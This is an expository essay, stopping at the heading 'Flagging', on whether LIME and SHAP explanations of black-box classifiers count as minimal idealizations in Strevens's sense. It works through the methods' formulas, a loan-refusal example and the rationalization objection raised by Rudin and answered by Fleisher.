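# Do LIME and SHAP Explanations Count as Minimal Idealized Models?

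## What LIME and SHAP report about a decision

LIME and SHAP explain single outputs of machine-learning models that people cannot otherwise follow. Each method takes one decision and assigns every input a number that measures how much it contributed. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

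The usual example is a refused loan. A bank's trained model rejects an application, and the applicant wants to know why. The bank's staff cannot find the reason by inspecting the model, so they run LIME or SHAP, which ranks high debt as the top factor. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) uses a similar case, in which the explanation presents high debt as "the largest difference-maker" for the rejection.

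The number beside "high debt" comes from a second, much simpler model that LIME or SHAP built to explain this decision, not from the bank's model. The simpler model adds up one term per item of information. The bank's model may work differently, so the explanation may describe a process that the bank's model does not carry out. Some critics think such explanations therefore cannot identify what made the difference to the decision, and dismiss them as rationalizations.

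The question matters in practice because both methods are still heavily used. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026), which criticizes both, calls them widely used. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a primer for clinical researchers, says that SHAP is often considered the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) uses LIME as its representative explainability method. None of these papers counts users, so the evidence for heavy use is the impression of people in the field.

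### Some vocabulary

A *black-box model* is a trained model that gets from input to output in a way people cannot follow. The ones that matter here are classifiers that make decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, traces the opacity to complexity and training. A training procedure adjusts numerical weights whenever the model makes a mistake, so nobody writes the model's rules, and a large neural network can have hundreds of billions of weights. Engineers know how each unit computes and how the units connect, but they still cannot say why the model gives a particular applicant a particular answer.

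A *feature* is one item of the input. Debt, income and postcode are features of a loan application. In a text classifier, a feature might be the presence of a particular word, and in an image classifier, a patch of similar pixels. An *attribution score* is the number LIME or SHAP gives a feature to represent its contribution to one output.

LIME and SHAP produce *post hoc explanations*, meaning that they are separate methods that explain a black-box model's decision after the fact and leave the model unchanged. The alternative is to use a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree. As Fleisher describes the rationale, post hoc methods are for cases where switching to a readable model would reduce accuracy or efficiency too much.

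The simple model used for the explanation is called a *surrogate model* because it imitates the black-box model. A *global* surrogate imitates it for every possible input, while a *local* surrogate imitates it only near one input. LIME and SHAP both explain locally, so their scores measure a feature's importance to one decision. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can be important globally but unimportant in a particular case, or the reverse. Postcode might affect many of a bank's decisions but not this refusal.

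*Fidelity* is how often, or how closely, the surrogate's outputs match those of the black-box model. Fleisher calls a LIME surrogate perfectly locally faithful when it classifies all the samples around the input as the original model does. This compares only the two models' outputs, not how they produce them.

Sullivan separates the *model-model question*, whether an explanation represents the black-box model correctly, from the *model-world question*, which concerns how the model relates to the thing it makes predictions about. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier that illustrates the difference. It sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. For one post, LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the words that influenced the classification. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism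 class. The list is worthless as information about atheism, but it shows a developer that the classifier was relying on email headers and would fail on text without them.

### How LIME gets its scores

LIME is "model-agnostic" because it requires only feeding inputs to the black-box model and recording the outputs. It works the same way whether the model is a neural network or a forest of decision trees.

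For the refused applicant, LIME starts from a simplified description of the application, a string of ones and zeros with one digit per feature. A 1 means that the feature keeps the applicant's own value, so the original application is all ones. A 0 means that the feature is off. To turn a feature off, LIME deletes a word from a text, paints a patch of an image gray, or substitutes a different debt total or salary in a loan application.

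LIME then perturbs the input by generating many variants of the application with randomly chosen features off, and it queries the black-box model on each. This produces a small artificial data set in which each row is a made-up applicant, labeled with the model's decision. The labels don't reflect whether such a person would repay a loan. The analyst chooses the number of variants. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 per explanation in their main experiments, while *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200.

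Next come the weights. LIME gives each variant z a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the original input x:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a measure of distance, and σ, the *kernel width*, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A small σ gives much weight only to near-copies of the applicant, while a very large σ weights all samples about equally, so the surrogate is effectively no longer local.

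Finally LIME fits a linear model to the weighted data. In full, it looks for the surrogate g that minimizes

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]²

Here f is the black-box model and z′ is the string of ones and zeros that describes the variant z. L is the *weighted loss*, which measures how much the surrogate's output differs from the black-box model's, giving more weight to variants close to the applicant. Ω is a *complexity penalty* that keeps the explanation short enough to read. In the original version, Ω is infinite for any surrogate with more than K features, which limits the explanation to K entries. Searching every possible set of K features would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues first pick K of them with Lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then calculate the final coefficients by least squares.

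Those coefficients are the explanation. The bank's report might show them as a bar chart, with high debt pushing toward refusal and a long employment history pushing toward approval.

LIME's coefficients reveal quite a lot about a black-box model when that model is itself linear. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Explaining the Explainer* that the coefficients are then proportional to the model's gradient, which is how fast its output changes as each feature changes. They also found that badly chosen settings can make LIME miss features that matter. Ribeiro and colleagues had already cautioned that if the model is highly non-linear even in the immediate neighbourhood of the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating the surrogate's fidelity on the perturbed samples and showing it to the user along with the scores.

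### How SHAP divides an output

SHAP is based on a method that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among participants whose contributions depend on one another. SHAP treats features as the participants and the model's output as the proceeds.

Applying the idea requires a value for the model's output when only some of the features are present. Most models cannot process an application with blanks in it, so SHAP fills the gaps from a *baseline*, a reference input or set of inputs that supplies values for the features it treats as absent. The notation v(S) means the output when the features in the set S keep the applicant's values and the rest take baseline values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes several ways to calculate this output. The simplest uses one fixed reference input. Another averages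 the output over many reference inputs. A third averages only over inputs that plausibly go with the features already present. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values in this third way, although the estimates they propose use the simpler versions. A different baseline can give different scores for the same decision.

The attribution score of feature i is then its Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

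M is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The formula can be read as replacing the baseline applicant's features with the real applicant's one at a time, in random order. The second bracket is the change in the output when feature i is replaced, and the formula averages this change over all possible orders. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

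With the scores in hand, SHAP has an additive surrogate:

g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ·zᵢ

Each zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φ₀ is the output for the baseline. In a medical example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average patient's risk is 10% and one patient's is 15%. SHAP might account for the five-point gap with two percentage points for age, four for blood pressure and minus one for current medication.

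The successive changes add up to the difference between the baseline output and the actual output whatever order the features are added in, so their averages do too. This means g matches the black-box model exactly when every switch is at 1, a property Lundberg and Lee call *local accuracy*. Because the match holds by construction, it is not evidence that the explanation is correct. A surrogate that attributed the entire refusal to the applicant's postcode would match the model's output just as exactly.

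Many ways of dividing the total satisfy local accuracy, but Lundberg and Lee prove that only the Shapley values also meet two further requirements. *Missingness* requires that a feature absent from the input get a score of zero. *Consistency* requires that a feature's score not go down if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The theorem takes v(S) as given, so it leaves the meaning of "absent" open.

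Exact Shapley values need v(S) for every possible set of features, and each added feature doubles the number of sets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about twenty. A common workaround, Kernel SHAP, samples some of the sets and estimates the scores by weighted linear regression. This is LIME's machinery with other weights. A set with |z| features present gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, |z|) · |z| · (M − |z|) ]

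where C(M, |z|) is the number of different sets of that size. The weights are symmetric: a variant that keeps all but one of the applicant's features counts exactly as much as a variant that keeps only one. LIME's weights fall off with distance from the applicant, while these rise again on the far side, near the baseline. SHAP is local because it explains one output. It does not stay in the neighbourhood of one input.

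### One rule, worked through

Suppose the bank's model refuses a loan only if debt is high and income is low, and ignores postcode. An output of 1 means refusal and 0 means approval. The applicant has high debt and low income, while the baseline applicant has neither and lives in a different postcode.

SHAP averages how much each feature changes the output over the six possible orders in which debt, income and postcode can be added. Adding high debt changes the output from 0 to 1 if low income is already present, and leaves it at 0 otherwise. Income comes before debt in three of the six orders, so debt gets a score of 1/2. Income gets 1/2 by the same reasoning, and postcode gets 0 because it never changes the output. Sarpong and Commey do the same calculation for the two features that matter, writing the rule as a product, x₁·x₂. They explain that the split is even because neither feature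 has any value without the other.

For LIME, suppose that the eight possible on-off patterns of the three features turn up equally often among the variants, and that each switched-off feature multiplies a variant's weight by a number k, which is at most 1. (LIME's exponential weighting does exactly this if the squared distance is the number of features switched off; k is then exp(−1/σ²).) Suppose also that the limit on length leaves room for all the features. Because the weight is a product of separate factors, the weighted sample behaves as if each feature were on with probability

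p = 1/(1 + k)

independently of the others. The coefficient for debt is the covariance between the debt switch and the model's output, divided by the variance of the debt switch:

(p² − p³) / (p − p²) = p

Income also gets p, and postcode again gets 0. If k = 1, there is no locality and both coefficients are 0.5. If k = 1/9, they are 0.9, and they approach 1 as k shrinks further. Lowering the applicant's debt alone would reverse the refusal, and so would raising their income alone, so close to the applicant each feature seems to determine the whole decision. In variants further away, the income condition often no longer holds, so changing debt has no effect, which lowers debt's coefficient.

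The surrogates' outputs can be set beside the model's own. LIME's include its intercept, which works out at −p².

| Conditions present | Black-box model | SHAP surrogate | LIME surrogate, k = 1 | LIME surrogate, k = 1/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt and low income | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| High debt only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Low income only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.81 |

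SHAP's scores are shares of the full distance from approval to refusal, so they add up to 1. LIME's scores are slopes, and with k = 1/9 they add up to 1.8. LIME's surrogate also misses the model's output for the applicant it is explaining, by a quarter when k = 1. Lundberg and Lee predicted this kind of error, because LIME's weights are chosen by rule of thumb and don't guarantee local accuracy. In the last column, the surrogate fits very well near the applicant but very badly at the baseline, where it returns −0.81 for a person the model approves. That error barely affects the fit, because a variant with both conditions switched off has at most 1/81 of the applicant's weight.

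Fidelity depends on how it is measured. If any output above 0.5 counts as a refusal, both LIME surrogates agree with the model in every row, though none of their outputs equals the model's. SHAP's surrogate matches the model's output exactly in two rows and gives exactly 0.5 in the others.

Both methods sort the features correctly in this example, giving debt and income equal positive scores and postcode a score of zero. For LIME, the result generalizes at least to text. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives the coefficients for rules that require several words to be present together, and reports large positive coefficients for the words in the rule and small ones for all the others.

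### What the methods misrepresent

Even in this example, which favors LIME and SHAP, neither surrogate works the way the model does. The model checks two conditions and refuses an applicant when both hold. The surrogates instead add up a separate contribution from each condition. SHAP therefore counts high debt alone as taking an applicant halfway to refusal, although in the model it has no effect unless the other condition also holds.

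A sum of separate terms also cannot represent an *interaction*, where one feature's effect depends on another. Suppose a second bank's model adds half a point for high debt and half a point for low income. The same applicant has Shapley values of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 at both banks. Yet if the applicant cleared the debt, the model's output would drop to zero at the first bank and to a half at the second, and the Shapley values don't show this difference. The distortion disappears when the black-box model is linear, though people seldom need LIME or SHAP to understand a linear model. Lundberg and Lee show that if the features of a linear model are independent, the SHAP value of a feature is its weight in the model times the gap between the applicant's value and the average one.

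LIME's limit on explanation length also distorts. If the analyst had set K to 1, LIME would have had to drop either debt or income. Since the two are tied, chance variation in the sample would have determined which one was dropped, and the report could have listed only "high debt". The use of on-off switches also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of image patches can explain this classifier, because the tone is not in any one patch.

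Both methods usually create made-up applicants by varying features independently, as if any debt could go with any income and any postcode. Real features depend on one another, as debt and income surely do, so some of these applicants could hardly exist, such as one with a surgeon's salary and a student's tax bill. The model's answers for them still go into the scores. Amoukou and Brunel object that the usual LIME sampling draws each feature from its own distribution without regard to the rest, so nothing guarantees that the model behaves on these samples as it does on real data. SHAP's official definition avoids the problem by averaging only over plausible combinations, but these averages are hard to estimate in practice. Lundberg and Lee offer independence as a simplifying assumption, which Kernel SHAP makes by default, according to Sarpong and Commey. They add that the simplified and official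 versions agree only if the features really are independent.

Finally, the analyst chooses the size of the neighbourhood, because nothing in the bank's model determines how close a point must be to count as near. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* sets the kernel width at 0.1, "to preserve locality", but another team could defend a different figure. *Green LIME* (2025) describes the choice of width as still under discussion, and as difficult or even impossible to make well when the shape of the model's decision boundary is unclear. This is a problem because people turn to LIME when the boundary is unclear.

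In the worked example, changing the width moved the scores between 0.5 and 0.9 but did not change their order or signs. With a real model, the width can also change the signs. Amoukou and Brunel trained a random forest, a model that pools the votes of many decision trees, on 80% of a German data set of 1,000 credit applicants with 20 features each. They ran LIME on the remaining applicants at one kernel width, then again at half that width. One coefficient in five changed sign, so features that had counted toward a decision now counted against it, although the model and the applicants were the same. This is one data set and one pair of widths, so the 20% figure may not generalize. SHAP has no kernel width to set, but its user must choose a baseline.

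## Minimal idealization and the idea of a difference-maker

The designers of LIME and SHAP chose to represent black-box models as sums, though most are not, because people can read a sum. Scientists often make similar simplifications, as when physicists calculate with frictionless planes or economists model everybody as perfectly rational. Philosophers of science call this *idealization*, which Weisberg (2007) defines in *Three Kinds of Idealization* as "the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories".

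That definition covers bad distortions as well as good ones. To tell them apart, Sullivan borrows a standard from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who thinks an explanation may misrepresent whatever made no difference to the outcome. The main difficulty is defining "made no difference".

### Leaving out, distorting and getting it wrong

Sullivan's everyday example of idealization is the map of the London Underground. Like any map, it leaves out a great deal, but it also draws winding tunnels as neat lines and makes the Circle line look like a circle. Leaving things out is abstraction, and a description with less detail can still be true in everything it includes. Drawing a bent tunnel as straight is idealization. *Idealization and abstraction* likewise treats abstraction as the omission of detail and idealization as a deliberate mismatch between a description and the world.

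An explanation of a loan decision can both abstract and idealize. It abstracts if it lists the applicant's debt and income and omits other details. It also idealizes if it assigns debt and income separate contributions when the bank's model only checks whether a debt condition and an income condition both hold.

Idealizations differ from errors in being deliberate. A mapmaker who accidentally puts a station on the wrong line has made a mistake, even if no passenger notices. LIME has inaccuracies of both kinds. Its designers chose the linear form deliberately, but when halving the kernel width changes a coefficient's sign, at least one of the two signs is probably an unintended error.

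Weisberg sorts idealizations by what scientists do and how they justify it. In *Galilean* idealization, they simplify a problem to make it solvable and expect to put the detail back later. In *minimalist* idealization, they keep only the factors that matter to the phenomenon and don't plan to restore the rest. In *multiple-models* idealization, they build several incompatible models of the same thing for different purposes. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, keep the same three kinds and argue that each has its own justification. A distortion can therefore fail by one standard and pass by another. Sullivan tests LIME and SHAP against Strevens's version of the minimalist standard.

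### Strevens's removal procedure

Strevens set out his account in *Depth* (2008) and returned to its treatment of idealization in the essay "How Idealizations Provide Understanding" (2016). He begins with the problem that events have too many causes. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and a window breaks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* says that a list of the physical influences on this event would be extremely detailed, and that most of them would affect only how the glass shattered. An explanation of why it shattered at all should leave those out.

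Strevens's procedure for dropping details that make no difference starts with a *causal model*, a set of true statements that together entail that the window breaks. These might include the statements that the rock is gray, that it weighs 400 grams, that it hits the glass at 15 meters per second, and that glass of this kind breaks under such an impact. The derivation must also go from cause to effect. One could infer the throw from the broken glass, but that would not explain the throw.

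Next, we remove statements one at a time. We can drop the rock's color because the conclusion still follows without it, but we must keep the rock's impact because the conclusion depends on it. We then make the remaining statements less specific, for example by replacing the exact weight and speed with "heavy enough and fast enough to break glass of this strength". According to *Depth*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the pared-down model may mention only influences that the original mentioned, and may contain only statements that the original entails.

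The paring stops when no other factor can be removed from the account without losing the outcome to be explained. Strevens calls the result an *explanatory kernel*, and the factors left in it are the *difference-makers*.

Which factors make a difference depends on how one describes the outcome. If the question is why the window broke into exactly this pattern of shards, the explanation has to include the precise speed and angle of the rock. Similarly, if a bank refuses every loan applicant with a risk score above 0.5, a factor that moves an applicant's score from 0.81 to 0.83 makes a difference to the score but not to the refusal.

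Strevens's notion of a difference-maker also differs from the everyday test, which asks what would have happened otherwise. Suppose Billy's rock shatters a bottle just before Suzy's rock reaches the same spot. If Billy hadn't thrown, the bottle would have broken anyway, so by a simple version of the everyday test his throw made no difference. For Strevens it did, because we can't explain how the bottle actually broke without Billy's rock.

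It is less clear that the procedure excludes Suzy's rock. Hall (2012), in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, raises this doubt with a small network of neurons. Neuron C fires and makes neuron E fire. Neuron A also fires and would have triggered E by a second route, but C blocks that route. The statement that A fired, together with the neurons' connections and the laws they obey, entails that E fires, since either C fired and triggered E or C did not fire and A's route was open. Without the statement about A, the entailment fails, so A passes the removal test even though it was only an idle backup. Hall looked through Strevens's official definitions and found no clause that clearly excludes A. A test for black-box models based on the procedure has the same problem, because one feature can back up another there too.

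### Why the account needs cohesion

Removing detail can also go too far. "A rock hit the window hard enough" can be weakened to "a rock or a sonic boom hit the window hard enough". The weaker statement follows from the original, so it is also true, and given the strength of the glass, it still entails that the window breaks. By the rules so far, it is an improvement. One could keep adding alternatives, such as bombs and earthquakes, until the explanation amounted to "something happened that breaks windows".

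Strevens blocks this with a further condition, *cohesion*. The different ways a model could be true must all be close neighbours as causal processes. A slightly heavier rock and a slightly lighter one are neighbours, but a rock and a sonic boom are not. The procedure therefore makes the model as general as possible while keeping it cohesive. Hall adds that the condition must apply to whole processes, not only to how they start. Two throws might differ very slightly at launch, yet one rock hits the window while the other misses it but breaks it with a sonic boom.

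The condition is as necessary for loan decisions as it is for the window example. Suppose the bank's model refuses anyone with high debt and low income, and also anyone under eighteen. If a forty-year-old is refused under the first rule, the statement "this applicant either has high debt and low income or is under eighteen" is true and guarantees a refusal, but the bank could not sensibly give it as the reason in the refusal letter.

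Cohesion is probably the weakest part of the account. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Strevens only hints at how to measure generality, cohesion and accuracy, and leaves open how to weigh them against one another. Strevens judges how close systems are by their fundamental physics, which causes trouble elsewhere in science. Biologists use the same pair of equations, the Lotka-Volterra equations, for the rise and fall of all sorts of predators and prey, though lions hunting zebras and spiders catching flies have little in common physically. Strevens accepts such explanations only relative to a *framework*, a background that the explanation takes for granted, and ranks them below explanations that need none. Potochnik, in *Explanation and Understanding*, replies that scientists show no sign of sharing this preference.

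The physical yardstick also fits software badly. A bank can run the same classifier on two different kinds of chip, and nobody would want two explanations of the refusal. Hall's alternative, which groups processes in whatever way best organizes causal knowledge of the field, seems more usable here. For a classifier, that presumably means grouping them by what the model computes.

### How a falsehood can flag what is irrelevant

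So far, the procedure yields a true account that contains only difference-makers. Idealization begins when a scientist puts some of the discarded factors back with values that are plainly wrong.

In *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, Strevens says the simplest way to idealize is to take a completely accurate model and set one of its parameters to a false value, often zero. A model of a thrown ball, for example, might have zero air resistance. If the idealization is good, the altered model still explains what the accurate one explained. Strevens admits that scientists almost never have the accurate model, and offers it as a starting point only to help us think about how the idealized model relates to the truth. With LIME and SHAP, unusually, the accurate model does exist. It is the bank's own model, which anyone with access can run even though it is too complex for anyone to follow.

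The false value makes the calculation easier. Strevens thinks it is also useful for *flagging*, or telling the reader that the factor doesn't matter. If a model leaves out air resistance, the reader can't tell whether the modeler forgot about it. Setting air resistance to zero, when everybody knows there is air, shows that the modeler considered it and judged it irrelevant.

Strevens gives an example from genetics. The sickling gene persists where malaria is common, even though two copies cause severe anemia, because a single copy gives considerable protection against malaria. Natural selection explains this without mutation or *drift*, the random component in how genes pass from parents to offspring. A modeler can remove mutation by setting its probability to zero. Drift has no such parameter, so some geneticists remove it by assuming an infinitely large population, in which chance fluctuations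 would average out. Strevens argues that this takes more than substituting a false value. The same is true when LIME and SHAP replace an arbitrary function with a sum, since this does not set any single parameter of the bank's model to zero.

### The ideal gas

The standard example of a good minimalist idealization is the ideal gas law. It relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas containing N molecules:

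PV = NkT

Here k is a fixed number, Boltzmann's constant. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, go through a common derivation. It starts from the *partition function*, which sums over every state the gas could be in, with E standing for the energy of each state:

Z = Σ exp(−E/kT)

Now comes the false assumption, that the molecules don't interact. If so, each molecule can occupy any part of the container regardless of where the others are, and the range of states open to it is proportional to V. For N molecules, this gives

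Z = Vᴺ · f(T)ᴺ

where f(T) depends only on temperature. Pressure is kT times the rate at which the logarithm of Z changes with volume. That rate is N/V, so P = NkT/V, which is the ideal gas law.

Real molecules attract and repel one another. To find out whether this matters, drop the false assumption and derive the more accurate *virial equation*:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

B corrects for interactions between pairs of molecules, C for interactions among three at a time, and so on. The series can continue to whatever precision is needed. If all the correction terms were zero, the ideal gas law would be exactly right.

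The corrections matter more when the gas is compressed. One mole of gas fills about 24,000 cm³ at room temperature and ordinary pressure. If B is, say, −100 cm³ and C is 5,000 cm⁶, the pair term is about −0.004 and the triplet term about 0.00001, so the ideal gas law is off by less than half a percent. If the same gas is compressed to 500 cm³, the terms grow to −0.2 and 0.02. Without the later terms, the right-hand side is then 0.82, and the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 22% too high.

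The idealization is therefore good only under certain conditions and for certain questions. At low pressure and high temperature, interactions have almost no effect on the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, so the assumption that molecules do not interact correctly marks interactions as irrelevant. At high pressure, interactions do make a difference, so the same assumption gives the wrong answer and physicists use other equations, such as the van der Waals equation. A gas also reaches a settled pressure and temperature only because its molecules interact, so an explanation of how it settles could not leave interactions out.

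Even at low pressure, the correction terms are tiny rather than zero. On a strict reading of the removal procedure, interactions therefore make a difference to the exact pressure, and the ideal gas law should fail. Strevens allows for this by accepting an explanation that is slightly less accurate if it is much more general. In his example, the other planets pull slightly on Mars, but an explanation of Mars's orbit may leave them out. Potochnik objects to making this a general rule, because astronomers are sometimes interested in those small pulls. Strevens's exception is reasonable, but anyone who applies the standard has to decide how small a difference must be to be ignored.

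### The Dutch nitrogen model

Sullivan contrasts the ideal gas with a case that went wrong. In 2021 RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, built a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as traveling only 5 km, but nitrogen from farms as traveling much further. As a result, farms got a disproportionate share of the blame relative to highways. The institute later removed the 5 km cutoff.

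Suppose a nature reserve lies 8 km from both a highway and a farm, and each deposits ten units of nitrogen there. The model would count zero units from the highway and ten from the farm, so it would attribute all the pollution to the farm, when the farm's true share is half.

Like the physicists' assumption, RIVM's cutoff is deliberate, simplifies the calculation, and replaces a nonzero value with zero. But the distance that road pollution travels makes a large difference to who is responsible for how much. A reader who took the zero as a flag would have wrongly concluded that roads don't matter beyond 5 km. Evidently, an idealization isn't justified just because it is well intended, makes the arithmetic easier, or belongs to a practice that is common in science.

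### What the falsehood itself contributes

Philosophers who agree that the ideal gas law is a success still disagree about why. Strevens thinks the false assumption adds to our understanding of gases by conveying that interactions are irrelevant. Sullivan and Khalifa disagree. They point out that the virial equation gives the same information without any false assumption, since we can see its correction terms shrink to almost nothing, although it takes more work. They add that the false assumption correctly indicates that interactions are irrelevant only because the accurate derivation confirms it. If the interactions had not dropped out, the assumption would have been misleading. They conclude that only the true parts of an idealized model have *epistemic value*, meaning value for getting at the truth, and that the falsehood is a convenience.

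A defender of Strevens could answer that people might never have noticed the irrelevance without the falsehood. Sullivan and Khalifa reply with a silly example in which people can grasp that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only by believing that gas particles are a community of sentient beings who have banished Einstein. The belief helps them, but nobody would say it has epistemic value. Sullivan and Khalifa add that making something noticeable is no virtue in itself, because prejudice and illusion can be very noticeable too.

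The philosopher Catherine Elgin gives falsehoods a larger role than Strevens does. *Understanding Realism* reports her view that science achieves so much with idealized models that we should stop thinking understanding consists only of truths. Sullivan and Khalifa read Elgin as suggesting that some falsehoods are valuable in their own right and not merely as a route to true beliefs. They reply, as before, that an idealized model draws attention to certain real features of gases, and that drawing attention is a convenience.

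The debate continued in 2026, though the two sides had moved closer. In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik reports wide agreement that idealizations are valuable for explanation and that explanations must meet some requirement of accuracy. Potochnik sides with those who think that falsity itself contributes to explanation. Scientists keep using the ideal gas law when they have more accurate equations, and Potochnik thinks this is because the added detail would hide the pattern they want to see. Potochnik would also shift the burden of proof to those who insist on truth, who would have to show what is gained by downplaying the falsehoods.

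Sullivan and Khalifa seem right about gases, where the virial equation gives physicists an independent check, but such checks are not always available in this form. Luo and Chua (2026) argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that philosophers have an overly idealized picture of how scientists remove idealizations, and that scientists can justify a model without reversing all of its distortions. The word "convenience" also understates the role of the falsehood in LIME and SHAP. The accurate alternative is the black-box model itself, which no one can read, so a user who rejects the convenient version may have no explanation.

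The dispute matters less for judging a particular explanation, because Strevens and his two critics agree that flagging succeeds only if the flagged factor really is irrelevant. Critics who reject that condition pose a more serious challenge. Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, holds that scientists may distort even a difference-maker if it is unimportant to their immediate interests, and *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* questions whether one can separate a model's harmless distortions from its accurate parts at all.

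### The standard in two clauses

Strevens's account gives a standard that an explanation of a black-box model can pass or fail:

1. The explanation keeps every difference-maker and represents it correctly.
2. The explanation distorts only factors that make no difference.

The second clause follows from the first, because an explanation that gets every difference-maker right can distort only the other factors. Stating both is still useful because they require different checks. To check the first, we start from the black-box model, find what made the difference to the decision, and look for each of those factors in the explanation. To check the second, we start from the explanation's known falsehoods, such as LIME's straight line or SHAP's made-up applicants, and work out whether the decision depended on anything they misrepresent.

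## The argument that these explanations are idealized models

A standard for good idealizations applies to LIME and SHAP only if their falsehoods are idealizations. Some critics think these falsehoods are just faults, and that a surrogate cannot explain the bank's decisions if it works differently from the bank's model. Fleisher replies that this objection would also rule out much of science.

### The rationalization objection

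In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that "explanations must be wrong." Her reason is that if a readable surrogate reproduced a black-box model completely, people could use the surrogate instead, so any surrogate used to explain a black box must be inaccurate somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases. Users can't know which cases those are, so Rudin concludes that they can't trust the explanations.

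Even a surrogate that closely matches a model's predictions may not explain them. COMPAS is a proprietary program that predicts whether someone will be arrested again, and it is widely used in American bail and parole decisions. The news organization ProPublica built a linear surrogate for COMPAS that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may well not use race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can match the program's predictions while using a feature the program doesn't. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations".

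In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) make a similar criticism about medicine. They argue that the reasons a post hoc method gives are not necessarily the actual reasons for the prediction, or even causally related to them. A doctor who reads these explanations may get only "ersatz understanding", the false impression of understanding the model better. Babic and colleagues make an exception for researchers who use many different approximations to form hypotheses they can then test.

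Fleisher calls this the *rationalization objection*, and restates it as an argument with three premises:

- **P1.** The surrogate does not compute the same function as the black-box model.
- **P2.** The surrogate is imperfectly faithful, so its outputs sometimes differ from the model's.
- **P3.** An explanation with both defects probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
- **Conclusion.** Post hoc explanations do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

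This conclusion is milder than the talk of ersatz understanding, since it allows that a surrogate might teach us a little, but too little to be useful. Fleisher chose this version because its premises are easier to defend and it would still show that the methods are inadequate.

Fleisher accepts P1 because a surrogate is meant to be simpler than the model. He accepts P2 for Rudin's reason, but that reason is weaker for local methods. If a surrogate agreed perfectly with the bank's model about one applicant and everyone similar, the bank would still need its model for other applicants. Fleisher allows that a LIME surrogate can be perfectly faithful near its input. P2 is safe as a claim about all possible inputs, but it is often, not always, true of the inputs near the applicant. His reply doesn't depend on this, because he disputes P3.

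### Why Fleisher rejects the third premise

The ideal gas law has both defects, since it ignores molecular interactions and its predictions are inexact. Yet students who study it learn something about gases. Similarly, Newtonian mechanics is less accurate than general relativity, but it still helps students understand why objects fall.

Fleisher holds that we understand why something happened if we grasp an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns. Grasping it means accepting it and being able to use it, for example to work out what would have happened with less debt. He takes his notion of cause from the philosopher James Woodward. On this view, debt is a cause of refusals if changing the debt, without separately changing anything else that affects the outcome, would change the outcome across a range of circumstances. Understanding also comes in degrees, so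 an explanation can leave a lot out and still be worth having.

The gas law alone doesn't refute P3, because P3 is qualified by "probably" and can survive a few exceptions. Fleisher has to show that LIME's departures from the truth are like the ones in successful science. He looks for three signs of this: simplification, flagging, and a focus on specific causal patterns. He treats each sign as *defeasible* evidence, so other facts can outweigh it.

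### Simplification

A patient person could compute a LIME surrogate's output with pen and paper, but a large neural network is too complex to follow that way. Fleisher argues that understanding some systems requires simplification, because a model of an economy, for example, would be unintelligible if it included everything that makes a difference.

But crude falsehoods simplify too. "The bank refuses everybody" is simpler than any LIME surrogate, and our applicant would learn nothing from it. Fleisher concedes this and claims only that when a *successful* model contains deliberate falsehoods that make it simpler, we have some reason to think they are idealizations. A model succeeds, in this sense, if it fits the data, makes useful predictions and has the other virtues scientists look for in a theory.

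The argument depends mostly on success, and the obvious measure of a surrogate's success is fidelity. The COMPAS case shows how fidelity can mislead, but LIME is less prone to that particular mistake. ProPublica used the records of real defendants, in which race, age and criminal history are correlated. LIME generates its own cases and varies the features independently, so a feature that the model ignores usually gets a score at or near zero, as postcode did in the loan example. The unrealistic applicants that LIME's critics complain about are useful for detecting such features.

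### Flagging

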